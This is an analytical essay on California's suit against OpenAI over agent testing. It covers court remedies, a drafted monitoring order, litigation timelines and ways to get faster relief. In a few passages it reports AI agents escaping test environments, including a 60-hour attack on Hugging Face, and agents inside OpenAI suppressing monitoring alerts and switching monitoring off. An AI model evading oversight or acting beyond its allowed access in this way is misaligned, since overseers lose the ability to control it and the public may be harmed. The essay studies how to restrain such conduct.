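As of December 2026, there are no public reports that California has requested a temporary restraining order or preliminary injunction. That is surprising because the state calls the danger continuing, and especially because California judges presume that the public interest favours an injunction when a government shows it will probably win under a law that authorises one. Bonta may want OpenAI's internal records first, since without them he would have trouble telling a judge exactly which tests to stop.

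The lawsuit's two legal grounds are unfair competition and public nuisance. It includes no claim for breach of the 2025 memorandum or of a charitable trust. Bonta can therefore sue OpenAI without reopening the restructuring, but neither ground would give a judge much reason to change who controls the company.

Suing the Foundation still has a practical advantage, because an injunction that bound both organisations would reach everyone with authority over the tests. The Foundation could not then approve something the Group was forbidden to do.

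#### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit singles out one company over a problem that every major AI lab has found. He said OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards, published technical and independent reports, and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from instructions. He added that the company would continue to work with Bonta's office on industry-wide standards.

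The first point does not rebut the deception claim, since OpenAI could have misled the public even if its competitors had the same problem. It is stronger against the unfairness claim, because a judge may hesitate to call OpenAI's failure unreasonable if nobody yet knows how to contain these agents reliably. The state could reply that a company without a reliable method should not have run the tests.

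OpenAI's improvements may matter more, because a judge has less reason to order changes the company has already made. But Boone reports that in October 2026, nearly three months after the Hugging Face attack became public, OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. This is good evidence that voluntary improvements have not been enough.

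### Drafting an order that works

Suppose California wins and the judge wants to turn OpenAI's promise of continuous monitoring into an enforceable duty. A short order could use these terms:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Scope | A "covered test" is any training run or evaluation, by OpenAI or for it, in which AI agents can run code without the safeguards of OpenAI's public models. |
| Duty | OpenAI shall record every command and network connection in a covered test. It shall stop all the agents within 15 minutes after any of them makes an unauthorised connection outside the test environment. |
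| Evidence | OpenAI shall store the records for two years where the agents cannot alter them, and give the court's monitor access within 24 hours. Once a month, without warning, the monitor shall stage a harmless escape and time the response. |
| Deadline | The duty begins 30 days after this order. OpenAI shall report every real escape to the monitor and the attorney general within 24 hours after it discovers the escape. |
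| Consequence | If OpenAI misses the 15-minute limit, it shall suspend covered tests until the monitor certifies that it has fixed the cause. |
| Review and end | The judge shall review the limits every 12 months. The order ends after four years unless the judge extends it for good reason. |

The judge would need expert evidence for the 15-minute limit. One argument for it is the earlier estimate that copying a trillion-parameter model's weights would take just under half an hour. An agent can do other kinds of damage much faster, so the limit might have to be shorter for tests of hacking ability.

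The attack on Hugging Face lasted about 60 hours, or 240 times the limit. To prove a violation of this order, the state would need only the records of when the first agent got out and when OpenAI stopped the last one.

Suppose the judge had written: "OpenAI shall maintain robust and continuous monitoring consistent with its Preparedness Framework." OpenAI could leave alerts unread at weekends and argue that its monitoring was continuous because it recorded everything. It could check one test in ten and call the system robust. It could also rewrite the framework. After another 60-hour attack, its lawyers could reasonably argue that the order had not clearly required more, which could be enough to avoid contempt.

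The detailed order has weaknesses too. OpenAI might leave one minor safeguard on and argue that the order no longer covered the test, much as Apple allowed links but made them pointless. The judge could prevent this by having the monitor decide in advance whether the order covers a test, with a right to appeal to the court within a few days. The monthly drills would also cause some false alarms and delays, and OpenAI could reasonably ask for fewer if it kept passing.

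In California's courts, suspending the tests is a better consequence than a fine. Someone who intentionally violates an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law owes up to $6,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. A single breach that lasted a full year might cost OpenAI about $2.2 million. The state could get much larger fines by agreement, for example $1 million for every hour after the 15-minute limit. At that rate, an escape as long as the Hugging Face attack would cost nearly $60 million. OpenAI would also find it much harder to challenge the fines later as criminal punishment, because it had agreed to them.

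## Whether a remedy can arrive in time

A court order on how OpenAI tests its agents is useless if the judge issues it after OpenAI has stopped running that kind of test. California sued in November 2026. If its case moves as fast as *Musk v. Altman* did, a court will rule on liability around August 2028.

### How long the cases took

Each entry gives the date of a stage and, in brackets, the number of months since the plaintiff sued.

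| Case | Filed | Interim ruling | Liability | Remedy | End of first appeal | Carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter v. Musk | July 2022 | July 2022 (under 1), fast trial only | None, settled | None | None | Oct 2022 (3.5) |
| Epic v. Apple | Aug 2020 | Oct 2020 (2) | Sept 2021 (13) | Sept 2021 (13) | Jan 2024 (41) | May 2025 (57), fees still disputed |
| Musk v. Altman | Aug 2024 | March 2025 (7) | May 2026 (21), claims dismissed | None | No ruling known | Nothing to carry out |
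| Steves v. JELD-WEN | June 2016 | None | Feb 2018 (20) | Oct 2018 (27) | Feb 2021 (56) | Jan 2025 (103) |
| Google search | Oct 2020 | None | Aug 2024 (46) | Sept 2025 (58) | Pending (73 so far) | Partly |
| Tornetta v. Musk | June 2018 | None | Jan 2024 (68) | Jan 2024 (68) | Dec 2025 (90) | Never, reversed on appeal |

In the five cases that did not settle, the median wait for a ruling on liability was 21 months. Ordinary lawsuits may end sooner, because these were unusually large disputes between parties who could afford to litigate, as a frontier AI developer also could.

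Early court orders are the quickest remedy, but they are rare. When Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled on Musk's request in March 2025, the last preliminary injunction she had granted was in Epic's case, according to *Federal judge denies Elon Musk’s request to block OpenAI for-profit conversion* (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025).

### Stays and appeals

A defendant who loses can ask for a stay, which suspends the order while a higher court considers the case. In federal court, an injunction remains in force during an appeal unless a judge suspends it. The judge considers whether the defendant is likely to win the appeal, whether the defendant would suffer irreparable harm without a stay, whether a stay would hurt others, and what the public interest requires. This is close to the test for a preliminary injunction, except that the defendant now has to meet it.

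California's state courts have a different rule, which could affect the state's suit against OpenAI. An appeal there automatically suspends an injunction that makes the defendant do something new, but not one that only forbids something. An order that "OpenAI shall record every command" would probably be suspended when OpenAI appealed. An order that "OpenAI shall not run a test without recording every command" has a better chance of staying in force, although judges look at an order's effect as well as its wording.

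Apple's case shows how long stays can delay a remedy. The courts suspended the 2021 injunction against Apple throughout the first appeal, so it did not take effect for 28 months, according to Epic Games' *Response to Application for Stay* (2026). Epic says Apple's later disobedience delayed the return of competition by more than two years and let Apple collect billions of dollars in excessive fees.

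After the Ninth Circuit upheld the contempt finding, Apple asked it to delay sending the case back to Gonzalez Rogers. The court agreed one business day later, before Epic had replied. On 28 April 2026 it reversed that decision, holding that Apple had not shown good cause, in an order that Apple (2026) attached to its next request. The Supreme Court refused a pause in May (The Star, *US Supreme Court declines to pause order holding Apple in contempt*, 2026), but on 30 June it agreed to review the contempt finding (Constantin, *Supreme Court will hear Apple's appeal over App Store contempt finding*, 2026).

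The case was still open in mid-November, when Epic told the justices that Apple's legal standard would lead to "a never-ending game of whack-a-mole", according to Law360's *'No Fair Ground Of Doubt'*. A ruling for Apple could make it harder to punish a company that obeys an order's words but defeats its purpose.

Whom a delay hurts depends on which rule applies in the meantime. Until January 2024 Apple could forbid links to other payment systems, so delay helped Apple. Since May 2025 it has had to allow them without a commission. Apple even proposed keeping that rule until the Supreme Court had finished, according to a report collected in *Apple Granted Stay Over External Purchase Fee* (Tsai, 2026). Epic replies that the delay is still harmful, because developers won't invest in links until they know what Apple may charge. A plaintiff suing an AI developer should therefore care at least as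 much about the interim rule as about the trial date.

An appeal can also be decided too late to help a plaintiff who loses in the trial court. In July 2023 a judge refused the FTC's request to stop Microsoft from buying the games company Activision Blizzard. The companies closed the deal that October, and the Ninth Circuit did not rule on the FTC's appeal until May 2025, 19 months later. It ruled for Microsoft, but by then a ruling for the FTC could not have stopped the closing.

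Federal courts decide only live disputes, so if a developer retires the disputed model before an appeal ends, the court may dismiss the case as moot. Courts make exceptions for disputes that keep recurring and for defendants who could resume the conduct. A plaintiff is more likely to qualify for these exceptions by challenging the developer's practice of releasing models without the promised tests, not just a single release.

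Slow appeals can also influence the choice of remedy. *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (Vaheesan, 2026) criticises two judges for finding that Google broke the law but declining to break it up. The second, Leonie Brinkema, refused in September 2026 to make Google sell its advertising tools. At closing arguments ten months earlier, she had worried that a forced sale would be hard to enforce while Google appealed. Conduct rules can take effect sooner, but they let the company keep what it gained by breaking the law. In the search case, the states have told the appeals court that Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*.

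### Counting in model generations

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.5 that November, Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November 2026. The average gap is almost exactly six months, not counting smaller updates such as Opus 4.1 and 4.6. OpenAI has sometimes moved faster, releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December.

At one generation every six months, the legal stages compare as follows. Twitter's suit is left out because it settled.

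| Stage, counted from filing | Fastest | Slowest | Model generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim ruling | 2 months (Epic) | 7 months (Musk v. Altman) | 0.3 to 1.2 |
| Liability | 13 months (Epic) | 68 months (Tornetta) | 2 to 11 |
| Remedy | 13 months (Epic) | 68 months (Tornetta) | 2 to 11 |
| End of first appeal | 41 months (Epic) | 90 months (Tornetta) | 7 to 15 |
| Carried out | 57 months (Epic) | 103 months (JELD-WEN) | 9.5 to 17 |

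Only an interim ruling is likely to arrive while the disputed model is still the developer's latest. When Musk sued in August 2024, OpenAI's main model was GPT-4o. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026, more than two months before the trial.

Capabilities can change a great deal within one of these stages. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out unfamiliar, game-like environments. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, frontier models scored under 1 percent when it launched in March 2026. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. Musk waited slightly less than those eight months for his interim ruling. One test can exaggerate progress, but a judge relying on expert evidence from March would have badly underestimated the models of November.

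For a change of ownership, funding rounds are a better measure of delay than model generations, because a company changes its corporate structure less often than it releases models, and each round brings in investors whom a court would have to protect. While Musk's suit was pending, OpenAI got a new valuation about every five months. Investors bought shares at valuations of $157 billion, $300 billion and $500 billion. By the verdict the company was worth $852 billion, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

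### What becomes impossible to reverse

A court can't reverse a decision once that would mean recovering knowledge, or anything held by people the court can't reach. Sometimes a judge could still order a reversal, but someone would have to pay more for it, often someone who did nothing wrong.

| Decision | Can a court reverse it later? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Issuing shares | Yes, at a cost that grows with each resale | A judge can change who owns a share, but innocent buyers need protection |
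| Offering a model on the developer's own servers | It can stop the service but not undo past harm | The developer can switch the model off |
| Using a model inside the company | It can stop the use, but removing the results is costly | The model's code and research are already part of other work |
| Training a model | It can stop the run or lock the weights | The computing time and the staff's new knowledge remain |
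| Publishing a method | No | Nobody can make readers forget it |
| Releasing weights | No, once outsiders have copied them | Most copies are beyond the court's reach |
| Losing staff | It can't order them back | The developer can only try to persuade them |

Internal use is the easiest of these to underestimate. Suppose a model that should not have passed its safety review writes half of a developer's new code for six months. A judge could end the model's use in a day, but engineers might need more than six months to find and replace its code. If the model also produced training data for the next model, the order would have to cover that one too. Outsiders might not know about any of this until a whistleblower or an investigator told them.

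Plaintiffs should use their first motion to block whatever will soon be impossible to reverse. An order against releasing weights can't wait for trial. A challenge to a share issue usually can, particularly if the judge makes the company warn every buyer about the claim. Delaware's protection for innocent buyers covers only those who had no notice, so a warning could keep the share issue reversible, though reversing it would still be costly. The warning would also lower the share price, so the company would fight it.

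### A safety commitment dropped 90 days before a release

Suppose a developer's board abandons a safety commitment on day 0 and plans to release a model on day 90. A donor, California's attorney general and a federal regulator each try to stop it. The comparison depends on these assumptions:

- The developer is based in California, has a charity as its parent and will offer the model only on its own servers.
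- It publishes its weakened safety framework on day 30, the last day California's SB 53 allows.
- The donor has standing, learns of the change on day 30 and needs 15 days to prepare a lawsuit and a request for an injunction. The judge rules 95 days later, as in Musk's case.
- The attorney general learns on day 10 because the developer has agreed to give early notice, and serves a subpoena that day. The state sues 47 days later, which is how long Rob Bonta took in autumn 2026. It requests an injunction immediately, and a judge rules in four weeks. California normally requires 16 court days' notice, so this is quick but possible.
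- The regulator has the kind of power proposed in Congress, and its orders take effect at once. It also learns on day 10 and spends 30 days testing the model. The 30 days are a guess.
- Each plaintiff has a good enough case to win.

| Month | Donor | Attorney general | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learns of the change on day 30 | Serves a subpoena on day 10 | Starts testing on day 10 |
| 2 | Sues on day 45 | Sues on day 57 | Blocks the release on day 40 |
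| 3 | Waits while the developer releases the model on day 90 | Wins an injunction on day 85 | The developer sues to lift the block |
| 4 | Argues the motion on about day 112 | The model stays unreleased | The model stays unreleased |
| 5 | Wins an injunction on day 140 | Both sides prepare for trial | A judge rules on the block |
| 23 | Gets a ruling on liability, at Musk's pace | Gets one at about the same time | No trial needed unless the dispute continues |

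The donor's order arrives 50 days after the release. It could still make the developer withdraw the model, but it couldn't undo any harm done in the meantime, and it would be almost useless if the developer had released the weights. By month 23, the developer would have released about three newer models.

A faster judge could rule in time to help the donor. The federal court in San Francisco and Oakland normally requires 35 days' notice of a motion, so the earliest ordinary hearing would be on day 80. The donor could also ask for a temporary restraining order just before the release. Unless the developer agreed to a longer period, the order would normally last no more than 28 days, including one extension. An order granted on day 89 would therefore expire by day 117, and the judge would have to hear the main request by then.

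The attorney general succeeds with five days to spare, but only because the state gets early notice. If the state, too, had to wait until day 30 to learn of the change, it would sue on day 77 and get a ruling on day 105. It is also optimistic to assume that the state would request an injunction quickly, since California is not known to have requested one in its current suit.

The regulator has 50 days to spare, partly because its order doesn't need a judge's approval first. A developer that disagrees has to sue and wait. That advantage depends on a law the United States does not have, and on a regulator that wants to use it. A mistaken order could also do serious harm by keeping a safe and useful model off the market for months.

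### Whether a pending lawsuit is enough

A lawsuit might change a developer's decisions before a court rules. A board that expects to explain itself to a judge may keep better records, delay a risky release or settle. After Twitter sued Musk to enforce their merger agreement, he completed the purchase before the case went to trial. OpenAI abandoned its first restructuring plan while Musk was suing the company and two attorneys general were reviewing the plan.

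There is also good evidence that a pending lawsuit can fail to restrain a company. OpenAI completed its revised restructuring while Musk's suit was pending, and its valuation rose from $157 billion to $852 billion. It might have risen further without the suit, but the threat clearly didn't stop people from investing. Apple seems to have changed its position only when it faced a binding deadline. It kept its 27 percent commission through months of contempt hearings. It proposed 15 percent in August 2026, after a Supreme Court pause of about 24 hours ended and it had to comply with the lower court's mandate, according to Law360's *Supreme Court's Apple App Store Pause Lifted After 24 Hours*.

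To show that a suit changed a developer's behaviour, a researcher could look for board papers written at the time that cite the suit as the reason. Many would be hard to get. Apple claimed legal privilege over more than 57,000 documents in the contempt case, although it later withdrew most of those claims. The researcher could also compare the developer with competitors that nobody had sued. If they all delayed releases in the same month as the developer, the suit probably doesn't explain the delay.

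A company's conduct after a case ends may be the best test of whether the lawsuit was restraining it. The American Bazaar noted that OpenAI no longer faced the threat of a forced restructuring once the jury had ruled against Musk. In September 2026, shortly before a deadline in its agreement with California, the OpenAI Foundation added a second independent director. A company that had been behaving well only for the court might have loosened its governance instead, so the appointment suggests that the agreement mattered more than the lawsuit. However, Musk's planned appeal means the threat had not completely disappeared.

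Pending litigation probably changes most when the company needs something from the plaintiff, as OpenAI did from the attorneys general but not from Musk.

### Ways to save time

**Advance notice** is the least burdensome improvement. A developer could promise that any weakening of its safety policy will apply only to models released at least 120 days after it publishes the change. In the example, a donor who learned of the change on day 0 could sue on day 15 and get a ruling on day 110, even at the pace of Musk's case. A company that releases a major model every six months could usually plan around the delay, though it would object if a competitor were about to overtake it. The promise has to be in the charter or in an agreement with the state, because otherwise the board could drop it on the same day as the safety commitment.

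**Agreed monitors** save parties time fighting over evidence. In November 2026 Epic complained that agreed search terms had found 122,884 Apple documents about its proposed commission and that Apple was withholding more than 99 percent of them. The judge ordered a random sample of 3,200, Tsai reports. A monitor who already had access to a developer's test records could give a judge the main facts within days. The agreement should say in advance that the attorney general may see the monitor's reports and use them in court, or the two sides will fight over those too.

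**Consent to a fast trial** can save more than a year. A developer and an attorney general could agree to take any dispute about a safety commitment to Delaware's Court of Chancery and ask for a trial within 100 days. The court could refuse, but Twitter's case shows that it can work to such a schedule. Musk's case might have gone to trial in autumn 2025 if the parties had accepted Gonzalez Rogers' offer. The developer would also have to promise to wait for the ruling. A fast schedule suits a question such as whether a committee approved a release, but it is less suitable for proving that a charity slowly abandoned its mission, because the plaintiff needs time to find the evidence.

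Agreement between the parties does less to speed up an appeal. The Justice Department and Google jointly asked for priority in the search case, hoping for oral argument as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. Even that date would be 15 months after the remedies ruling. Meanwhile, in the trial court, Google accuses the government of demanding more than the judge intended, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

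**Control rights in a charter** can work without a court. If a charity or trust must approve every weakening of a safety commitment, its refusal takes effect the day it votes. If it can also replace the board, it can do so before a court begins to consider a lawsuit. If the company disputes the vote, Delaware's fast procedure for contested board seats can settle who is in charge in about three months, or half a model generation.

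The charter must also stop the board and ordinary shareholders from removing these rights without the holder's consent. Even then, the holder has to be willing to use them. That is doubtful at the OpenAI Foundation while most of its directors also sit on the board they would have to replace.
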